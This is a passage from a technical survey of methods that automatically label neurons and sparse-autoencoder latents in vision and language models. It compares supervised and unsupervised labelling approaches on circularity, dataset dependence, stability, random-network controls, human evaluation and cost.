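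Oikarinen and Weng therefore argue that different models should write and simulate an explanation, and that the simulator should judge concepts as people do. By this standard, CLIP would be a poor choice for scoring explanations from CLIP-Dissect and FALCON, since *CoSy* lists both methods as depending on it. The same concern applies to text, since GPT-4 both wrote and simulated the explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

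Testing explanations with a different model reduces the problem but may not remove it. Oikarinen and Weng used one SigLIP model to find explanations and a more powerful one to test them, and models of the same family may share mistakes. On the ResNet-50, explanations based on SigLIP's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for those based on human class labels. They say this is likely because SigLIP could choose from more concepts and probably applied them more as the simulator did. Some human-made categories also had names the simulator may not have recognized, such as "leporid", the family that includes rabbits. The advantage persisted with a simulator from another model family, but models that learn from similar captions could still share errors.

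This type of test may therefore favour unsupervised methods. Scoring labels against annotations can instead favour supervised methods. For example, Network Dissection chooses the label with the highest IoU, so it has an advantage in any comparison that measures IoU with the same annotations.

Human raters provide a more independent test, but measuring correlation with them is difficult. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated in their crowd-sourced study that having three people rate every ImageNet validation image for one label would cost about $600. Raters also made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images. In the earlier example, a rater with that error rate would correctly identify about 52 of the 60 dog pictures but also mark about 122 of the other 940 as dogs.

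The researchers reduced the cost to $0.72 per label by showing each of 90 images to two raters. They mostly selected images with a large product of the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate, each measured relative to its average. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of being selected. This required about a thirtieth as many images as random selection for the same accuracy.

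To deal with mistakes, they combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present. If the prior is 0.01 and both raters answer yes, the probability becomes

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

where 0.87 is the chance that a rater is right. The researchers calculated the results once with this fixed prior and once with SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. If SigLIP's estimate is 0.5, the same two answers give a probability of 0.98. SigLIP's estimates made the results more accurate in their preliminary tests, but they also brought back some of the dependence on a model that human ratings were meant to avoid.

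Oikarinen and colleagues found that people and SigLIP ranked labelling methods in a similar order, which suggests that circularity did not determine the overall result. The one notable exception was on the ResNet-50, where Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth of five methods in the SigLIP simulation, third when the researchers combined human ratings with SigLIP's estimates, and second when they used the fixed prior. In that last ranking, the gap between second and third place was smaller than either score's standard error.

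## Whether labels survive a change of data

Held-out test inputs usually come from the same dataset as the inputs used to produce the label, so a label can score well on them and still be wrong for other data.

### Three meanings for one neuron

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran four collections of text through BERT: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT adds a special marker to each sentence, and the researchers treated the 768 numbers that the last layer outputs for this marker as the activations of 768 neurons.

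Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those asking what a song means. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described people handling objects, such as a man taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions might have confidently labelled the neuron "song titles".

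To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

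The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which mix all the neurons, produced patterns as often as single neurons did. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. But in AlexNet, random mixtures matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. One possible reason for the difference is that a function like ReLU gives single neurons a special role, and BERT's output numbers don't pass through one.

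### Why the top sentences look alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each sentence is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. The four collections occupy regions of this space different enough that a linear classifier could tell most of them apart with high accuracy.

In a simplified space with two dimensions, questions about songs might lie around (3, 9) and descriptions of battles around (3, −9). A neuron that measures only the first coordinate has an activation of about 3 on both groups, although they are far apart. If one collection contains the songs, another contains the battles, and nothing else in either collection activates the neuron as strongly, its top examples will be songs in the first and battles in the second.

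This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction often come from one cluster. The annotators then notice the theme of the cluster, even if the neuron doesn't track it. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the space can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction. Moving that way from any starting point leads to more sentences with the concept.
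- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one collection occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

Only a global concept would justify the same label on every collection. To look for such concepts, the researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent, and for a few of these pairs the frequency rose in some collections and fell in others. If the collections were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.5 per cent. Some global concepts therefore exist, but most relationships in any one collection don't hold in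 all the others.

The third source of the illusion is the annotators, who sometimes found patterns in random sentences. They also differed in how readily they found patterns, from about 0.6 per direction for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

Merging the collections wouldn't solve the problem, because for most pairs of collections, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations didn't overlap. The top ten of the merged collection would therefore all come from one of the two. Labelling the neuron separately on each collection would reveal the disagreement. The evidence comes from whole-sentence representations in the last layer of one model, and the researchers checked two earlier layers only informally.

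### Two annotated datasets, two labels

Human annotations don't prevent this problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet-18 scene classifier, first with 19,733 images from ADE20K and then with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both are annotated collections that form part of Broden. Of the 123 neurons they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets.

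| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | Autobus | 0.067 | Bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | Runway | 0.071 | Airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The first difference is only in wording, and the second may arise because aeroplanes and runways appear together. The others would lead to quite different predictions about the neuron.

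Polysemantic neurons could explain such results, since a neuron that responds to both horses and pool tables could be labelled "horse" with one dataset and "pool table" with another. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this explanation because the concept chosen with one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 in the other. However, these low scores don't rule out polysemantic neurons, because a rare concept can have a low IoU even if it always activates the neuron. If a neuron is active on 10,000 pixels and the dataset contains only 300 horse pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.03. A concept can be much rarer in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of those from ADE20K.

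The dataset also matters when researchers choose the concept in advance. TCAV, another supervised method, looks for a direction in a layer's activation space that separates images with a concept from images without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found such directions for 32 concepts in each dataset. The directions detected their concepts well, but the directions from the two datasets for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical.

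Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense for describing the network's ordinary behaviour, but an auditor may also need inputs that are rare in the training data or that nobody has annotated, such as the Chinese watermarks that changed one of INVERT's labels.

### Noise too faint to notice

Some labels change even when the pictures look the same. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) added random noise to the probing images for a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The table gives the percentage of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer whose label changed at each noise level. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Even the highest level left the pictures visually unchanged.

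| Noise level | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. For Network Dissection, any new label counts as a change, even a near-synonym. For MILAN, a description counts as changed if its BERTScore against the original is 0.642 or lower. Srivastava and colleagues set this cut-off after judging 500 pairs of descriptions by hand.

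Noise can change Network Dissection's labels only by changing the activations of the network under study, because the annotations stay the same. MILAN's captioner also receives the noisy images, so some of the changes in MILAN's labels may come from the captioner. MILAN uses only a few top images, and a slight change in the ranking can replace some of them.

Network Dissection's labels were more stable in earlier layers. In one middle layer, none of them changed at a noise level of 0.02. When faint noise does change a neuron's label, another label probably scored almost as high before the noise was added, but this isn't visible when a method reports only the top-scoring label.

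### What a guarantee would require

Chance also affects which images a probing dataset contains. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates how much this can distort the scores. It assumes that the images are independent random draws from one distribution and that the list of concepts is finite. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the score of every concept on the probing images is within r of its true score over the whole distribution. For accuracy,

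r = √(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The method may overrate the concept it chooses by this much and underrate the best one by as much, so the chosen concept is at most 0.046 worse than the best. A list of 20,000 concepts raises r only to 0.026, but halving r takes four times as many images.

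Other scores need more data. For AUC, n in the formula becomes nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images with the concept. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, r rises to 0.73 in the example, which makes the guarantee useless for a score between 0 and 1. For IoU, only images that activate the neuron or contain the concept count towards n, so 500 such images give an r of 0.10. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee, but it failed the sanity checks on scores, so estimating it reliably helps little.

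The paper also proposes a way to measure how stable a label is, called Bootstrap Explanation:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset until the sample is as large as the original. The same image can appear more than once, and others will be missing.
2. Run the labelling method on this sample and record the label.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label occurs.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

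If the label is "crosswalk" in 70 of 100 runs, "road" in 20, "stripes" in 6 and something else in 4, the set contains "crosswalk", "road" and "stripes". For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs increased computing time by only about 30 per cent, because the network and CLIP had to process each image only once.

The table compares Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three image networks. Both methods use Broden's images and concepts. The set sizes are for sets that cover 90 per cent of the runs.

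| Network | Most frequent label, Network Dissection | Most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | Set size, Network Dissection | Set size, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect on two of the networks but much less stable on the third, so neither is more stable in general. On average, CLIP-Dissect gave a neuron its most frequent label in only half to two-thirds of the runs, even though every run drew on the same images.

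The paper gives a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The limit holds only if the right concept is on the list and its true score exceeds every other concept's by a margin Δ. With accuracy as the score and the same 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the formula limits the chance of a wrong label in a single run to 0.7 per cent if Δ is 0.05, but gives no useful limit if Δ is 0.03. Near-synonyms and the separate meanings of a polysemantic neuron often have similar scores, so the guarantee is weakest in these cases, which are also the ones where labels are most doubtful.

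The guarantee's formula treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse one dataset, so if that dataset is unrepresentative, many runs may make the same mistake. The proof also ends with a different formula from the one in the theorem. The observed frequencies are still useful for measuring how sensitive a label is to the choice of images within one collection, but they can't show whether it would change with another. For example, resampling the Quora questions could return "song titles" for neuron 221 nearly every time, even if another dataset would give a different label.

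### Labelling an untrained network

Another check is to score an untrained network on the same text. If it scores as well as the trained network, the scores can't be evidence that the labels describe something learned in training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several random versions of those models. One version used the weights from before training. Another replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a third did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

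Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each one to distinguish excerpts with correctly highlighted tokens from excerpts with wrongly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the AUC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

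The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still give each token a consistent starting vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that activates only on "Friday". The explanation "the word Friday" is correct and easy to test, but it reflects the input rather than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that activates on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39. Entropy tended to be lower in the random networks. It rose from layer to layer in the trained network but not in the random ones. The latents therefore did differ, but the scores missed the difference.

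In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the study, one commenter accepts the result but attributes part of it to the labelling procedure. The commenter points out that all three sample latents from a random network in the appendix responded to single tokens. This fits the entropy results. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't prove that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, not that they find nothing more.

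A related control leaves the language model trained but makes part of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 with three restricted kinds. One kept the latents' directions at their random starting values, one kept them close to those values, and one froze the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90.

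This comparison is weaker evidence against the labels than it may seem. A label describes when a latent is active, and the first two kinds could still learn this. Directions in the second kind could also move, since they needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting values. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with one that training favours. The third kind is the strictest test for labels, but it still uses a trained model's activations, and random directions in BERT's activations also produced convincing patterns.

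### Which failures depend on the family

Supervised and unsupervised methods both label a neuron from top examples drawn from the probing dataset, so gaps and coincidences in that dataset affect both. Both can also produce labels for untrained networks. Heap and colleagues showed this for unsupervised methods, and La Rosa and colleagues' supervised search returned colour formulas for untrained neurons.

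Supervised methods also have the problem that changing the images usually changes the available concepts or how people annotated them. The label "autobus" became "bus" although the neuron had not changed. An unsupervised method can keep the same word list when the images change, which makes it easier to tell whether the images caused a new label. However, its labelling model also processes the new images and can describe them incorrectly, as MILAN's captioner may have done with the noisy images.

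When two datasets produce different labels for a neuron, researchers can test each label on the other dataset. For neuron 239, they could measure what percentage of horse pictures in ADE20K and of pool-table pictures in Pascal activate it, using the same activation threshold. Unlike IoU, these percentages don't fall just because a concept is rare. If both are high, the neuron responds to both concepts and needs both labels. If horses activate it only in Pascal, it may be responding to something that accompanies them there, such as grass or a fence.

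## What comparisons of the two families show

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect differ in their word lists, their scores and their use of location, so comparing them can't isolate what human annotations contribute. Two studies come closer to isolating that contribution because they keep the search the same and replace the human labels with a model's estimates.

### One method with two sources of labels

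*Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of the crowd-sourced study described earlier, compares single-concept Linear Explanations based on human class labels with ones based on SigLIP's probabilities. It scores each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's probabilities for the concept.

| Network | Human class labels | SigLIP's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
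| ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.241 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.270 | 0.297 |

The SigLIP version scored 35 per cent higher on the ResNet and 10 per cent higher on the vision transformer. SigLIP was also used for the scoring, which gave that version an advantage.

SigLIP could also choose from a longer list of concepts. In the earlier ResNet-50 results for explanations with several concepts, the longer list accounted for about 0.04 of SigLIP's advantage of 0.09. The other 0.05 may come from agreement between SigLIP and the scorer. It may also reflect a real weakness of the ImageNet labels, which give each picture only one class even if it shows other things.

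How a method uses labels can matter more than their source. INVERT also picks a concept from human class labels, but it scored 0.134 on the vision transformer, half the score of Linear Explanations with such labels. On the ResNet, it scored slightly higher, at 0.187.

### Human masks and machine masks

La Rosa and Gilpin made a similar substitution for logical formulas. Their open-vocabulary compositional explanations need no annotations of the probing images:

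1. The user types one or more lists of concepts.
2. For each list, an open-vocabulary segmentation model assigns every pixel of every image to the concept it most probably shows. This produces a mask for each concept.
3. The method uses these masks to find a formula for each of five activation ranges, exactly as Clustered Compositional Explanations does with human masks.

Each pixel can count as only one concept from a list. If a list contains both "animal" and "cat", a pixel on a cat can count as only one of them, even though both are correct. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend putting broad and narrow concepts in separate lists.

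The comparison of human and machine masks covered 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The probing images came from ADE20K, and both versions used that dataset's concept names. The table omits the third range, for which the paper gives two different open-vocabulary scores.

| Range of activations | Mean IoU with human masks | Mean IoU with machine masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 |
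| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between neurons, which has a standard deviation of 0.044 in the highest range. But similar scores don't show that the two versions are equally correct, because the search measures each IoU against the masks it used to choose the label. For example, the segmentation model often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines, so a neuron that responds to such tanks could get the label "arcade machine" with a high IoU.

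The labels differed more than the scores. The two versions shared 86 and 91 per cent of their concepts in the two lowest ranges, where many neurons get default labels, but only 56 per cent in the highest. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12 per cent of the concepts to differences in how finely the masks divide things. Another 17 per cent were mismatches between concepts that usually occur together, and 19 per cent between concepts that seldom or never do. In this last group, the neuron often responded to a visual pattern missing from the list, and each version gave a different approximation. The human annotations are no more reliable in such cases.

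The machine masks did worse with a short list of concepts. Pascal VOC has annotations for only 20 kinds of object and leaves the rest of each picture as background. On 50 neurons, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.077 with the human masks and 0.051 with the machine masks. The machine masks probably scored lower because the segmentation model had to assign every wall and patch of sky to one of the listed objects. Adding a concept to a list can also change the masks of the others, so users have to regenerate the masks for the whole list.

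### Where annotations don't exist

Machine masks helped most clearly with a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. La Rosa and Gilpin treated its dataset, CUB, as having no suitable human masks, so the supervised version had to use ADE20K's images of rooms and streets. Its labels included "pool table" and "car". Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using images like the training data, which would have prevented this but required new annotations.

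A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary could label the bird pictures only with general words such as "bird". In the highest activation range, its labels covered 67 per cent of the active pixels, but the neurons were active on only 3 per cent of the area the labels covered. The neurons evidently responded to something more specific than birds in general. The open-vocabulary version could use species names and descriptions such as "blue bird's wing", and its mean IoU was 0.077, compared with 0.029 for the fixed vocabulary. Its lists of concepts still depended on earlier human work, because they came from the categories CUB's annotators had used.

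La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. Participants judged how many of the concepts appeared in at least some of the active regions ("aligned"), had the right level of detail ("precise") and helped with the network's task ("relevant").

| Network | Source of masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human annotations | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
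| Scenes | Fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human annotations of other images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

On scenes, the open-vocabulary version scored at most 0.21 points higher than the human annotations, while individual ratings had standard deviations of more than one point. The large difference in relevance on birds was almost inevitable because furniture is irrelevant to identifying birds. The fixed vocabulary scored highest for alignment on birds because "bird" fits nearly every picture. Participants saw only active regions, as in some other tests, so they had no evidence that the label was too broad.

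### Three methods on one scene classifier

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared three whole methods in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They used Concept Induction, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 to label the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier. Fourteen of the neurons did not activate for any image. For the others, the researchers applied their 80 per cent rule, described earlier, to pictures from Google Images. They counted a confirmed label as validated if a second set of its pictures activated the neuron significantly more than pictures of other labels did.

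| Method | Neurons with a validated label | Distinct validated labels, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 12 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction performed best, but this depends on counting distinct labels. GPT-4 had more neurons with a validated label.

The reported numbers of distinct labels also don't match the results for individual neurons. Concept Induction's 19 validated neurons include two labeled "skyscraper", so they have 18 distinct labels. GPT-4's 25 validated neurons have 14 distinct labels, because the two labels that failed, each on one neuron, passed on others. One of these failures may be a misprint, since the paper gives a p-value of 0.164 beside a z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to about 0.016.

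Counting distinct labels favours detailed descriptions. GPT-4 was asked for types of object or a "general scenario", and it often answered with a scene. Three validated neurons had the label "Living Room", for instance. Neurons can correctly share a label if they respond to the same thing, which is plausible close to the output of a network that classifies living rooms. Concept Induction received only object tags, not scene names, so it described one neuron as "shower_stall, screen_door" where GPT-4 wrote "Bathroom Interior". Over 95 per cent of the pictures for either label activated the neuron, so the test doesn't show which description is better.

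This comparison also included only one unsupervised method among the three, CLIP-Dissect, because GPT-4 worked from human annotations of the objects in the images.

CLIP-Dissect made some surprising mistakes. It labelled neuron 48 "bedroom", although only 9 per cent of bedroom pictures activated it. Concept Induction labelled the same neuron "road", and every road picture activated it. CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary included "road", because it gave that label to another neuron. It also labelled seven neurons "restaurants" and one "mississauga", after a Canadian city. The small probing dataset may have contributed to these mistakes. If the researchers kept the usual setting of 100 top images, these made up 7 per cent of the 1,370 images and probably included many weak activations.

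The false-alarm rates are not comparable between methods either. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both labelled neuron 49 "bedroom", and about 96 per cent of each method's bedroom pictures activated it. Other pictures activated it 56 per cent of the time in CLIP-Dissect's test and 36 per cent in GPT-4's, but each test took these other pictures from that method's remaining labels.

Dalal and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to detect each method's concepts from the activations of all 64 neurons. Average accuracy was 91.5 per cent for Concept Induction, 91.6 for CLIP-Dissect and 87.6 for GPT-4. The researchers raised Concept Induction's figure to 96.0 per cent by keeping only its 22 most accurate concepts, but they chose these after the test. The classifiers use the whole layer, so they can succeed even when a label belongs to the wrong neuron. CLIP-Dissect's high accuracy suggests that its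 labels described things the network represents, even when it assigned them to the wrong neurons.

### A ranking based on generated pictures

*CoSy* compares a supervised method, INVERT, with two unsupervised ones, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, on 50 neurons from each of six networks. Stable Diffusion XL generates pictures of each label, and the test compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. One score is the AUC. The other is a scaled mean activation difference:

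MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on ordinary images) / (standard deviation on ordinary images)

If a neuron averages 1.2 on the generated pictures and 0.4 on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the MAD is 4.

| Network | AUC, MILAN | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, INVERT | MAD, MILAN | MAD, CLIP-Dissect | MAD, INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
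| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT had the highest AUC on four networks and tied on a fifth, while CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD on five. CLIP-Dissect's scores were usually much closer to those of INVERT, a supervised method, than to those of MILAN, the other unsupervised method.

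MILAN's labels did little better than random ones. As a check, the researchers tested output neurons, for which the correct class names scored an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 and random class names scored 0.44 to 0.49. MILAN's result is partly due to a limit of the test, because MILAN often produced abstract descriptions, such as "similar patterns", that an image generator can't easily draw. Such descriptions would also be of little use to an auditor.

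INVERT and CLIP-Dissect score similarly, but these scores are a limited basis for comparing them. INVERT chooses labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage on that score, as *CoSy* acknowledges. Both scores also failed the sanity check for labels that are too narrow, so the benchmark shows that pictures of a label activate the neuron, but not that the label covers most of what activates it.

The exception is DINO, a vision transformer trained without human labels. On DINO, INVERT's AUC fell to 0.73, while CLIP-Dissect's was 0.95. ImageNet's class names may suit networks trained on those classes better than networks that learned their own categories. This explanation is tentative because the test included only one network of the second kind.

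CLIP-Dissect did much better in *CoSy* than on the scene classifier of Dalal and colleagues. *CoSy* used different networks, gave the method 50,000 probing images, and added the dataset's class names to its word list. The weak result on the scene classifier is therefore not enough to judge the method.

### What the crowd-sourced study measured

The largest human comparison uses correlation, which did pass the sanity checks. *Beyond Top Activations* first scored the methods with SigLIP and chose the five best. It then tested the labels from those five for 100 neurons in each of two networks. For every neuron and label, three raters judged each of 180 images. In each task, a rater saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept.

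The researchers selected images much as in the preliminary version, but now with probability

q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x)

where q_SigLIP is the earlier selection based on activations and SigLIP's estimates, and p gives every image the same probability. The second term gives images that SigLIP misjudges a better chance of selection. Each image then counts in proportion to p(x)/q(x).

Raters were wrong about 23 per cent of the time, a much higher rate than the 13 per cent that Oikarinen and colleagues had estimated in the preliminary version. At this rate, a majority vote is unreliable for rare concepts. If the prior probability of the concept is 0.05 and two of three raters say it is present, the probability that they are right is

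0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) = 0.15

A majority vote would count the concept as present. Even if all three raters say yes, the probability is only 0.66.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and combining ratings in this way reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together they cut the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

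The table shows the average correlations. "Fixed" means every image had the same prior of 0.05, and "SigLIP" means SigLIP's estimate for each image was the prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
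| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column, but the size of its lead depends on whether the fixed prior or SigLIP's estimates were used. With the fixed prior, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network. Its score on the vision transformer more than doubled with SigLIP's estimates. These estimates made the results more accurate in tests, but they may favour Linear Explanations, which had used SigLIP to choose its labels.

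Even with SigLIP's help, the best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with neuron activations, which means they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Each label was a single description, so it could not list the separate meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Labels for some neurons did much better. One neuron in the vision transformer responded almost only to mountain goats and ibexes, and its label had a correlation above 0.5.

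INVERT was the only supervised method in the human test, and its rank varied from second to fourth. The researchers left out Linear Explanations with human labels, although it had the second-highest SigLIP score on the vision transformer. As a result, the human test did not include the study's only direct comparison of label sources.

The researchers also ran a test that did not use SigLIP for scoring. For each class in another image collection, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name. They then used AUC to measure how well the neuron's activations separated that class from the others.

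| Image collection | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations again came first, but on scenes it was nearly tied with CLIP-Dissect. INVERT came last on scenes, possibly because its labels came from ImageNet, which mostly names objects. A test on ImageNet alone would not reveal this disadvantage of fixed annotations.

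### Why the language-model methods did not win

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use more capable models than the other methods but did no better. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to their focus on highly activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and to greater variation in the quality of their descriptions.

The first reason is plausible. A language model that receives only the top images could easily label the earlier dog neuron "spaniel", which would lower the correlation score. But concentrating on top images can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect does so too and usually scored higher than both. Using all the images doesn't guarantee a good result either. INVERT ranks every image, but with the fixed prior it scored slightly below Describe-and-Dissect on both networks. The quantity a method optimises also seems to matter. INVERT optimises AUC, which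 favours narrow labels, while Linear Explanations fits activations directly, which gives it an advantage when correlation is the score.

The evidence for the second reason is weaker. If the descriptions' quality varied more, the scores should vary more from neuron to neuron. With the fixed prior on the ResNet, the standard errors were 0.008 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.010 for MAIA, compared with 0.009 to 0.011 for the other methods. Each average covers 100 neurons, so the scores varied about equally. Rating errors could hide a difference, but the published figures don't show one. Greater variation wouldn't lower an average unless the bad descriptions outweighed the good ones. MAIA produced some complete failures, including the label "Undetermined Selectivity", and some of the best descriptions in the study, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature".

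The choice of language models is another possible cause. The researchers ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and MAIA with GPT-4o from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models. A better test would use the same language model and vary the images it receives, for example by adding some that activate the neuron moderately. If the descriptions became broader and their correlations rose, this would support the first explanation. For GPT-2 XL, however, Bills and colleagues found that including lower activations made explanations worse.

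### Choosing between the families

None of these comparisons shows that one family is better overall. The leading method was often one that the researchers had helped develop, or one that optimises something close to the evaluation score. Concept Induction did best in a study by its developers, Linear Explanations did best on correlation, and INVERT usually did best on AUC in a benchmark by some of its developers.

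The methods differ more clearly in the time and money they require. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates how long each would take to label all 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor: about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect, about an hour each for Network Dissection, MILAN, INVERT and Linear Explanations, 55 hours for Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours for MAIA. MAIA also cost about $65 in fees for every 100 neurons. These figures leave out annotating images, which is the main work in using a supervised method on new data but is unnecessary when a suitable dataset already exists.

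| Type of method | Costs | Vocabulary | Localisation | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
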